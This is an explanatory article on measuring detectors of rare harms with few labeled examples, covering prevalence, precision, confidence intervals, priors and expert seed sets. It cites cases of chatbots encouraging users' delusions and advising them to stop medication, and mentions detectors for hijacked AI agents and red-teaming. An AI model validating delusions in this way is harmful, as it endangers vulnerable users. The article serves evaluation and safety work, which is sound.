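# How to measure a harm detector when almost no labeled examples exist

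## What is being measured, and why is it hard for a new harm?

Online platforms and AI companies use automatic detectors to find harmful material because their users produce far more text and images than people can review. A detector is a model that takes in a piece of content, or a whole conversation, and outputs whether it falls under a harm category. A harm category is a class of harmful content or behavior defined by a written policy, which sets out what counts as a violation and what is exempt. A company has years of past cases for checking a detector of an old problem such as spam, but it may have only a handful for a newly noticed harm, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. The company still needs to know how often the detector is right before using its output to block replies, close accounts or send conversations to human reviewers.

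### Two ways to build a detector

The older way to build a detector is to have people label a large number of items as violating or not, then train a model on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two openly downloadable detector models, points out that a detector built this way is never given the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the items labeled unsafe have in common, and if the rules change, the developer has to retrain it. Gathering the labels is also slow. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, said that covering one new type of content usually took several months and "thousands, if not millions" of examples.

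The newer way is to hand a language model the text of the policy together with the item, and ask for a verdict. When the model gets no labeled examples of the category at all, this is zero-shot policy-following. Meta had an early version, with one mode that used only a description of the policy and another that added fewer than 50 examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a later one: they reason in writing about how the policy applies and then classify, so a developer can revise the policy and run them again without any retraining. OpenAI recommends them for emerging harms and for developers who lack the samples to train on. It also concedes that detectors trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning over every item is slow and expensive. In some domains, self-harm among them, it therefore runs both kinds in sequence. A small trained model picks out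 content in the domain, and a reasoning model reviews what the small one picked. (Whatever the first model misses never reaches the second, so the recall of the pair cannot exceed that of the first.)

Building a policy-reading detector takes no labels, but measuring one takes as many as measuring any other detector. A team facing a new harm can therefore have a detector running long before it has any labels to check it against.

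### The basic measures

A hypothetical chatbot service handles one million conversations a day. In 1,000 of them, the chatbot encourages a delusion in a way that violates the policy. Those 1,000 are the positives, and the other 999,000 are the negatives. Prevalence, the share of all items that are positives, is 0.1%.

Here, "violates the policy" means violates it according to the gold label, which is the label treated as correct and usually comes from trained experts. Experts do not always agree. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When the researchers labeled messages themselves, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.613, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The worked example ignores this disagreement and assumes that the gold labels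 are right.

Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a flag. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 10 how well each message matched a description, for instance of a chatbot misrepresenting itself as sentient. They counted 7 and above as a match for most descriptions, but required at least 9 for those concerning harm, because they wanted few false matches there and accepted losing some true ones. Every measure below describes a detector at one particular threshold. A detector that only answers yes or no also strikes a balance between false flags and missed cases, but that balance depends on the model and the wording of the prompt, and is harder to adjust.

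Suppose the detector flags 5,000 of the day's conversations, and 800 of those are positives. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Negatives | 4,200 | 994,800 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of positives that the detector flags: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positives: 800 of 5,000, or 16%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the detector wrongly flags: 4,200 of 999,000, or about 0.42%. Specificity is one minus that rate, here 99.58%. Researchers often fold precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single number, F1:

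$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.16 \times 0.80}{0.16 + 0.80} \approx 0.27$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious case. Recall also depends on how a study treats items the detector declines to answer. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on content moderation, counts a positive as missed when the detector declines to answer. A study that dropped such items would report a higher recall for the same detector.

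Most people start with accuracy, the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. Here it is (800 + 994,800) / 1,000,000, or 99.56%. But a program that never flags anything scores higher, at 99.9%, because it gets all 999,000 negatives right, even though it finds no harmful conversations. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general, and adds that false alarms create a further problem, since overloaded reviewers start to overlook the true ones. In the example, reviewers would read a little over five harmless conversations for every harmful one. That may be tolerable for a review queue, but it would be indefensible as a basis for closing accounts automatically.

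### Why precision does not travel

Suppose the same detector, at the same threshold, is tested on a balanced set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, both drawn at random from the same traffic. It flags 800 of the positives, as before, and 0.42% of the negatives, or about four. Precision is now 800 out of 804, or 99.5%, and F1 is 0.89. These scores are higher only because the set has far fewer negatives for the detector to flag by mistake.

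The general relation follows from counting. If prevalence is $\pi$, recall is $R$ and the false positive rate is $F$, then flagged positives make up a share $\pi R$ of all items and flagged negatives a share $(1-\pi)F$, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

It is easier to see what is going on if one divides true flags by false ones:

$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

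The detector contributes only the second factor, which in the example is 0.80 / 0.0042, or about 190. On a balanced set the first factor is 1, and there are 190 true flags for each false one. In real traffic the first factor is 1/999, and there are 0.19. With recall and false positive rate held fixed, the measures move as follows:

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 0.89 | 89.8% |
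| 10% | 95.5% | 0.87 | 97.6% |
| 1% | 65.8% | 0.72 | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 16.0% | 0.27 | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 1.9% | 0.04 | 99.6% |

Accuracy climbs while precision collapses, which is one more reason to leave it out.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. In the running example, too, raising recall from 80% to 100% would lift precision only from 16% to about 19%, while halving the false positive rate would lift it to about 28%.

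A small balanced test set is nearly useless for estimating the false-alarm rate. With 1,000 negatives, the expected number of false alarms is four, but a tester might well see two or eight by chance. Precision on the test set would be 99.8% with two and 99.0% with eight, a difference that is easy to overlook, but the implied precision on real traffic would be 29% or 9%.

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) checked this arithmetic against real outcomes in finance, where the problem has the same structure. Their detector looked for economic announcements by scanning futures prices for sudden jumps, and official calendars showed which detections were correct. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates. On the US central bank's meeting days, every date had an announcement, so every detection was correct. On the first Fridays of months, 82% of dates had one and precision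 was 91%. On a broad range of business days, 10.5% had one and precision fell to 18.3%. Averaging the first two precision figures would have predicted 95.5% for the third set, while the formula above predicted 17.7%. The detector had a very poor false positive rate of about 36% all along, but testing on the central bank's meeting days could not have revealed it because those dates included no negatives.

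Evaluations of AI safety detectors routinely use test sets like this, which make detectors look better than they would in real use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormally behaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, and none of the eleven varied the share. One detector they tested would rank a random attacked session above a random clean one 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions its precision was only 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports that precision also collapsed for language models that judge whether a text hides a manipulative intention, already at a prevalence of 5%, which is fifty times the figure in the running example. Some papers do include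 a warning. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tests moderation on 934 risky and 566 benign items and states that this mixture is not an estimate of real traffic.

So precision and F1 from a balanced set cannot be carried over. Huang and colleagues argue that recall and the false positive rate can be, and one can use them to recompute precision for the real prevalence. This works only as far as the test items in each class resemble the real ones. In Huang and colleagues' data, recall was 90% on the central bank's meeting days and, by the counts they give, about two thirds on the other dates. The resemblance matters as much for negatives. Abbasi and colleagues held prevalence at 2% and changed only the share of hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that look suspicious, and precision moved between 3.9% and 11.7%. For a delusion detector, hard negatives would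 include collaborative fiction, religious conversation, or a user describing a past psychotic episode. If the negatives in the test set are mostly recipes and programming questions, the measured false positive rate will be lower than the real one.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a language model as a detector of suicidal thoughts and self-harm in conversations from a mental health service. Several of them work for the company that makes the chatbot Ash. They had clinicians label 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's verdicts, and six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model flagged all six and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Precision was still only 54.5% (6 of 11 flagged conversations) because the prevalence was 1%. If the same error rates held at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would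 be about 11%.

### Why the labels are missing

Rarity alone makes positive examples slow to collect. At 0.1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains one positive on average, and more than a third of these samples contain none. Finding 50 positives this way means reading about 50,000 conversations. Real rates can be this low or lower. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

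A new harm also has no archive of labeled examples, so old logs may be full of positives that no one has marked. The first confirmed cases tend to come from news stories, lawsuits and support groups, which over-represent extreme cases. Moore and colleagues got their 19 logs from volunteers who answered a survey and from a nonprofit community for people whom AI had harmed, and some of the participants had already appeared in prominent press coverage. Those logs are valuable and contain 391,562 messages, but the messages come from only 19 people, and messages from one person resemble each other.

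These conversations are private, so people outside the company usually cannot see them. Even insiders face restrictions. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyze only single transcripts, so they would mostly miss a delusion that builds up over weeks of separate chats.

User complaints, which help with spam and harassment, may not help much here. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A person whose chatbot has just confirmed their belief that the neighbors are spying on them sees nothing to complain about. Complaints will therefore be unrepresentative as well as scarce, because they will come disproportionately from people who have since changed their minds.

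For some categories, the law restricts who may hold examples. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that creating or possessing such material was illegal in all contexts, so developers could not test directly whether their models would produce it and used indirect methods instead. UK law has since changed. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a "Technology Testing Defence" under which a minister can permit chosen organizations to possess image generators built for abuse material, for purposes such as testing. In the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, some states such as Arkansas exempt adversarial testing, but the exemption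 does not protect testers from stricter federal law.

Finally, the definition of the harm may still be changing. Moore and colleagues began with 53 descriptions of user and chatbot behavior and ended with 28, after three rounds of labeling messages, comparing their labels with the model's, and rewriting the descriptions where the two disagreed. OpenAI likewise warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions. When a team revises its policy, some of the few labels it has may become wrong.

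### Three questions that get confused

Someone who asks "how good is the detector?" may want to know whether it recognizes the examples already in hand, how common the harm is, or how much of the harm it misses in real use, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

Recognizing known examples is the easiest to test. It takes a set of collected positives, plus some negatives to measure the false positive rate. But if blatant cases reach the team first, a detector could flag 38 of 40 collected cases, a recall of 95%, and still have only 80% recall in daily traffic, as in the running example.

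Prevalence is the share of conversations in the traffic that contain the harm, and it does not depend on the detector. The share of conversations flagged does not measure prevalence, because it changes with the detector's threshold. In the running example, the detector flags 0.5% of conversations, five times the true prevalence. A rate from a collection of known cases does not measure prevalence either. Moore and colleagues found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages, but they had gathered logs from people who reported such harm and left out logs that showed no delusions, so the figure should not be read as a rate for chatbot users in general.

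How much the detector misses is the hardest of the three to measure. In the example, the 200 missed conversations are among the 995,000 that the detector did not flag, about one in 5,000, so checking the flagged ones will never find them. Comparing two detectors can show which one misses more, but not how much either misses. In November 2026 OpenAI released an image classifier for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Finding the same number with 52% as many flags would mean that precision nearly doubled and recall stayed about the same. The comparison gives no information about abusive images that both tools miss.

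The early partners' results for that classifier, also reported by Newsroom America, are easy to confuse but cannot be compared, because each measures something different. One partner's reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is precision above a high threshold. Another partner banned the user in one of every four flagged cases, a rate that depends on its rules for banning people. A third found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving sexualized drawings or animations, which is recall on one kind of image. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published for the classifier does separate offline evaluation, on prepared test sets, from online evaluation, and it includes a section on what precision means in online evaluation.

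Stamatis and colleagues looked for missed cases in two steps. First they ran their language-model detector over 20,000 real conversations and sent clinicians the ones that it flagged but the product's own safety classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed. This step could not find cases that both systems had missed, so the researchers also needed the random sample of 600. They found no such case in it, but the sample had only six positives, so the 95% interval for the language model's recall runs from 54% to 100%. The researchers also describe a user who had created a private code with the chatbot, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colors for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger.

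## How much can ten, twenty or fifty labeled positives show?

Suppose a team has ten conversations in which a chatbot is confirmed to have encouraged a delusion, and the detector flags all ten. Measured recall is 100%. But a detector with a true recall of 80% would also flag all ten about one time in nine (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.107), so the result is only weak evidence against a true recall of 80%.

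Statisticians treat the number of positives caught, $k$, as binomial. Each of the $n$ positives is an independent trial, and the detector catches each with the same probability $R$ (the recall), so $k$ varies by chance around $nR$. The same model applies to precision, where the trials are flagged items, and to the false positive rate, where the trials are negatives.

### From a count to an interval

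A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method, the Wald interval, takes the measured proportion $\hat p = k/n$, where the detector catches $k$ of $n$ labeled positives, and adds and subtracts $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If the detector catches all ten of ten positives, the interval has zero width at 100% recall, even though ten examples can't establish that recall is perfect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of fewer than 50 items with high true proportions. The Wald interval often included the true value less than 90% of the time, and at some sample sizes 60% or less. Bootstrapping, which means recomputing the measure on many random resamples of the data, also gives a zero-width interval when all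 ten positives are caught, because every resample contains only hits. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against bootstrapping for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

Two other methods work. The exact or Clopper–Pearson interval asks which values of recall are compatible with the count. Its lower limit is the recall at which catching $k$ or more would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper limit is the recall at which catching $k$ or fewer would. For ten out of ten, the lower limit solves $R^{10} = 0.025$, which gives 69%. (The interval of 54% to 100% that Stamatis and colleagues reported for six out of six comes from the same calculation.) The Wilson interval is a formula, with $z = 1.96$:

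$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The interval's center is the detection rate after adding about four imaginary positives to the data, half caught and half missed, so it is below 100% even when the detector catches every real positive.

| Caught | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
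| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% | 78% to 97% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

Anglin finds both methods reasonable. The exact interval covers the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is wider than necessary. Arawjo therefore prefers Wilson, as do Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based only loosely on the simulations. The exact interval is still valid for ten positives, but it is so wide that it mostly shows the team needs more of them.

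F1 is not a simple proportion, so neither formula applies to it. Anglin instead adds one imaginary item to each of the four cells (true and false positives, true and false negatives) before bootstrapping.

### The rule of three

When an event never happens in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. This limit is the rate $p$ at which $n$ trials would have a 5% chance of producing no events, so $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

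The rule is most useful for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags none of 1,000 negatives, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1% and recall of 80%, that rate would give nearly four false flags for each true one, or a precision of 21%. To show that precision is at least 50%, the team would need about 3,750 negatives with no false alarms. The team can collect that many because almost every randomly chosen conversation is a negative at this prevalence.

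Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests of whether a model produces harmful output. If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of that size would find no harmful responses 59% of the time.

By this rule, catching about 60 positives with no misses is enough to show a recall above 95%. For ten out of ten, the rule gives a lower limit of 70%, and the exact calculation gives 74%. Both differ from the 69% in the table because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the table's intervals put 2.5% on each side.

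### How many positives are enough?

To pin down a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, a team needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

positives. Anglin, using a slightly different interval, gets 245. If the team finds its positives by labeling random conversations at 0.1% prevalence, it will have to label about 246,000 of them. At one minute each, that is about two years of full-time reading for one person. Settling for 10 points either way brings the number down to about 61 positives and 61,000 labels, while insisting on 2.5 points pushes it to nearly 1,000 positives.

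Estimating precision takes far less labeling than estimating recall, because it only requires a sample of flagged items, which the detector has already found. In the running example, labeling about 207 randomly chosen flags would be enough to estimate the precision of 16% to within 5 points. A team may therefore know its detector's precision quite well while knowing almost nothing about its recall.

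### Why the intervals are still too narrow

All of this assumes that each positive is fresh evidence. Suppose a team has 50 positives, but made them by rewording ten conversations in five ways each. A detector that catches one version will probably catch the others, so the 50 are worth much less than they appear. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

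Here $m$ is the number of items per group, and $\rho$ describes how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 3, so 50 positives give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Anglin puts this effective size into the Wilson formula, after reducing it further because there are few groups. If the detector catches 45 of the 50 positives, the interval widens from 79–96% to 63–98%. Kaur warns against doing the same with the exact interval, which is only defined for whole numbers of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence directly.

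The effect of related examples varies widely between test sets. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, checked its 200 harm queries by comparing short runs of characters. It found 38 redundant ones, all from a single source of questions about laboratory protocols. Treating the 200 as independent made intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.11, which is tolerable. This kind of check catches shared wording but would miss a story retold in different words. The effect was much larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 question variants for each underlying rule. Results within a rule had a correlation near 0.9, so the design effect was about 40 and the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. A team can make this correction only if it has recorded which examples came from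 which original.

Running the detector several times on each item does not add positives either. Kaur's example is the safety report for the chatbot Claude 2, which used five sampled responses to each of 328 prompts. That makes 1,640 responses but only 328 independent prompts.

The correction does not work if one person wrote all the examples, because the data then contain only one group and cannot show how much results would differ with another author. The interval applies to examples that this person might write, and it may be quite wrong for users' actual conversations.

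Setting the threshold on the same positives used to measure recall causes a different error, an upward shift of the whole interval. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this error in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes, and picked the cutoff score that looked best in each sample. In samples of 100 people, which contained about ten cases on average, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 and recall came out 6.4 points too high. With 1,000 people, it was 1.8 points too high. When they fixed the cutoff in advance, the average error stayed under one point at every size. Choosing the best of several prompts on the test examples can cause the same error. A team short of positives can set the threshold on negatives alone, for instance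 at the score that only 0.1% of ordinary conversations exceed, and keep all its positives for measurement.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

Suppose detector A catches 18 of 20 positive conversations and detector B catches 12 of the same 20. A paired test compares the two detectors' results on each conversation, so it may show a difference even though their Wilson intervals, 70–97% and 39–78%, overlap.

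The McNemar test uses only the items on which the detectors disagree. Say A alone catches seven positives and B alone catches one. If the two had equal recall, each of these eight disagreements would be as likely to favor A as B. The exact version of the test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as seven to one, in either direction, which is $2 \times (1+8)/256 = 0.070$. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called mid-*p*, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/256, and gives 0.039. One of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a transplant, has the same seven-to-one split. Across 9,595 scenarios, the mid-*p* test's rate of false findings never exceeded the nominal 5%. The exact test's rate barely rose above 3% even with 100 pairs, which means it misses real differences.

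Arawjo also recommends mid-*p* for small samples, along with the Bonett–Price interval for the difference. Here that interval runs from about 2 to 53 percentage points, so A probably has the higher recall, but its advantage could be trivial or huge. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian paired method, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute.

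If the two detectors disagree on fewer than five examples, the mid-*p* test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every disagreement favors the same detector. Averaged over the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues tried, an 80% chance of detecting a difference required 24 pairs when the difference was 35 points, 43 when it was 25, and 104 when it was 15. They caution that these averages should not be used to plan a particular study, but the figures suggest that 20 positives can only separate detectors that are very far apart. The team should also run the test on negatives, since A may catch more positives simply because its threshold is lower.

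### What a prior adds, and when it supplies the answer

With so few positives, it is natural to want to use what the team already knows, such as the detector's recall on an older category. Bayesian estimation does this by starting from a prior, a distribution over the values that recall might plausibly have, and updating it with the data. For a proportion the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that act like imaginary positives caught and missed before the test. After $k$ real catches out of $n$, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta($\alpha + k$, $\beta + n - k$), and its mean is a weighted average:

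$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha+\beta+n} = w\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} + (1-w)\,\frac{k}{n}, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the prior. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) explains that the prior counts as much as $\alpha + \beta$ observations, so a larger sum means that more real evidence is needed to outweigh the prior.

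The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every recall from 0 to 100% as equally likely and carries as much weight as two observations. If the detector catches ten out of ten positives, this prior gives a mean recall of 92% and a 95% credible interval of 72% to 99.8%. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if one accepts the prior. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from the flat prior performed about as well as Wilson intervals.

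Now suppose the same detector had 80% recall on an older category, encouragement of self-harm, and the team gives that result the weight of 20 observations, a Beta(16, 4) prior. If the detector then catches ten out of ten delusion examples, the posterior mean is 87% and the interval is 73% to 96%. The lower limit has barely moved, and two thirds of the weight in the estimate comes from the self-harm data. If the detector had caught only five of the ten, the posterior mean would still be 70%, and the team might not notice that delusions are much harder to detect.

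A heavier prior can make the recall estimate absurd. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* gives the example of a Beta(460, 40) prior taken from published measurements, which counts as much as 500 observations. With that prior, a detector that missed all ten new positives would still have an estimated recall of 90%. The paper limits how many observations a prior can count for, based on the prior's source.

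*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) gives the prior less weight. The study measured a classifier that finds rooftop solar panels, and fitted its Beta priors to data from many regions. In regions with the minimum number of labels, the prior contributed about 5% of the precision estimate and about 25% of the recall estimate. A 25% share means three real observations for every imaginary one. By that standard, ten positives would support a prior worth only three or four observations.

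Pooling more sources may not make a prior more informative. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates a prior from public evaluations of AI systems, giving each benchmark equal weight so that the largest does not dominate. The overall mean was 0.507, almost exactly the flat prior's mean of 0.5. Bowyer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the knowledge needed to choose an informative prior well is usually missing or unreliable.

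A detector's precision in one category may be a poor guide to its precision in another. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked a well-known ranking of security risks from OWASP, an organization that publishes guidance on software security, against public incident records. Three language models voted on which of 20 categories each of 6,639 incidents belonged to, and a human reviewer checked samples of the results. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, and 13% for attacks on the vector databases that store text for models to search, even though the same three models labeled both. Some of this gap must come from differences in how common the categories are, since precision depends on prevalence. Even so, a prior that allowed for both 13% and 93%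 would have to be nearly flat.

For one category, the reviewer had checked a single item. The reported precision was 33%, with a 90% interval of 3% to 78%. These are the figures for Beta(1, 2), the flat prior plus one wrong label, so the prior supplied two thirds of the estimate. Lambros and Wilson rightly comment that the result reflects how little they measured. For the 342 incidents drawn from a database of AI harms, they had no precision checks and used the flat prior alone, which has a mean of 50%.

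Lambros and Wilson's choice for unmeasured recall is harder to defend. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had not measured recall directly on the AI-harm incidents, so they assumed a Beta(1, 101) prior, which has a mean of about 1%. At 1% recall, there are about a hundred real incidents for each one the models found. They call the prior conservative, and it does widen their intervals, but it carries as much weight as 102 observations. If the models were later tested on ten known incidents and caught all ten, the recall estimate would rise only to about 10%.

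None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the gold labels. One person, the project's author, decided the gold labels for all 1,200 incidents. That reviewer's first, blind label disagreed with the models' consensus 75% of the time, and the reviewer's final label overrode the consensus in 553 cases. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to ambiguous categories, but with only one reviewer they could not measure how often a second expert would have decided differently.

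## What can examples from experts and red-teamers show?

A team facing a new harm usually gets its first positives by asking experts and red-teamers for them. Experts on the harm, such as psychiatrists, write conversations that violate the policy or find them in existing records. Red-teamers, who test a system by trying to make it fail, get the chatbot to produce others. These first positives are called seed examples, and together with suitable negatives they make up a seed set.

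### Building a seed set

Experts first split the policy into types of violation, so that forty versions of one situation aren't counted as forty different examples. For a policy against encouraging delusions, one type might be a chatbot agreeing that the user's neighbors are spying on them, and another a chatbot telling the user to stop taking medication because they were never ill.

Each type needs subtle examples as well as blatant ones. To get both, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, wrote a prompt for every combination of ten types of risk (including collusion with delusions), three levels of clinical severity and three degrees of directness in how the user describes the symptoms. Four chatbots answered each of the 90 prompts, which produced 360 responses to rate.

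The team also needs hard negatives, and a good one differs from a positive only in the detail that matters. OpenAI has published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to reply to a user who says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot takes the fear seriously but says that no outside force can do that. If the chatbot had agreed with the user, the conversation would be a positive. A detector that reacts to any talk of stolen thoughts would flag both versions.

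At least two experts then label every item independently, without seeing the detector's verdict or the writer's intention. (Someone who sets out to write a violation may produce something the policy exempts.) In Jafari and colleagues' study, three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales together and practicing on spare examples, then rated alone without knowing which chatbot had written each response. Where labels differ, the experts discuss the item and agree on a gold label. The team should also keep the original labels, because they show which items were contested.

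Finally, the team locks part of the set and doesn't look at it while wording the prompt or choosing the threshold. All versions of one original example have to go on the same side of the split. A detector that works from a written policy needs few examples for development, so the team can lock most of the set. But 40 locked positives spread over eight types leave only five per type, and if the detector catches all five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 48% to 100%.

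### What a score on the set means

A seed set tests whether the detector recognizes the types of violation the experts thought of. Failing this test is more informative than passing it. If the detector misses eight of ten conversations in which the chatbot advises a user to stop taking medication, the team has found a weakness, regardless of how common such conversations are.

The set can't measure recall in real traffic. That would require a probability sample, in which every item had a known, nonzero chance of being drawn, or at least good enough estimates of those chances to correct for them with importance weights. Nobody knows how likely a psychiatrist writing examples would be to think of a given real conversation or something like it.

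Suppose the detector catches 19 of the 20 blatant positives in a set and 11 of the 20 subtle ones, so its recall on the set is 75%. If nine tenths of the positives in real traffic are subtle, recall there would be 59%, and if nine tenths are blatant, it would be 91%. This range reflects only uncertainty about the mix, since it assumes that the recall measured for each type is exactly right. Precision on the set is an even worse guide to precision in real traffic, because the team chose the ratio of positives to negatives.

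For this reason, results by type are more useful than one overall score. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests based on platforms' own safety policies, the average F1 across detectors on Instagram's rules was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

A seed set can make recall look too high or too low. Experts may write examples that are clearer than real conversations, which makes recall look too high. Red-teamers often keep the examples that the current detector gets wrong, which makes its recall look too low and distorts comparisons with other detectors. If two detectors each have 80% recall and make their mistakes independently, then on a set of only the positives that the first one missed, the first has 0% recall and the second still has 80%. A team can avoid this selection bias by finalizing the set before running any detector on it.

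A language model can write variations on the seed examples, and a search of traffic can find similar conversations. Both methods make the set larger, but they start from what the experts had already thought of.

### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

The best-known use of expert-rated hard cases for this kind of harm is OpenAI's work on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, published in October 2025. More than 170 clinicians contributed by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of real ones and giving advice. The company wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and desirable replies. It then measured how often users show signs of distress, how often ChatGPT's replies fall short in real traffic, how clinicians judge its replies, and how an automated grader judges them on difficult test conversations.

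| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Desired replies on hard test sets, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

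The first two rows are estimates of how many users and messages show possible signs of each problem, with some overlap between the three problems. They don't measure how often ChatGPT does harm. Gizmodo converted the psychosis figures into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. In the suicide column, the share of users counts explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

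OpenAI says its detection must accept some false positives to get useful recall, but the post reports neither precision nor recall. This is a serious gap because the messages are so rare that a false positive rate of just 0.01% would produce as many wrongly flagged messages as the whole psychosis estimate.

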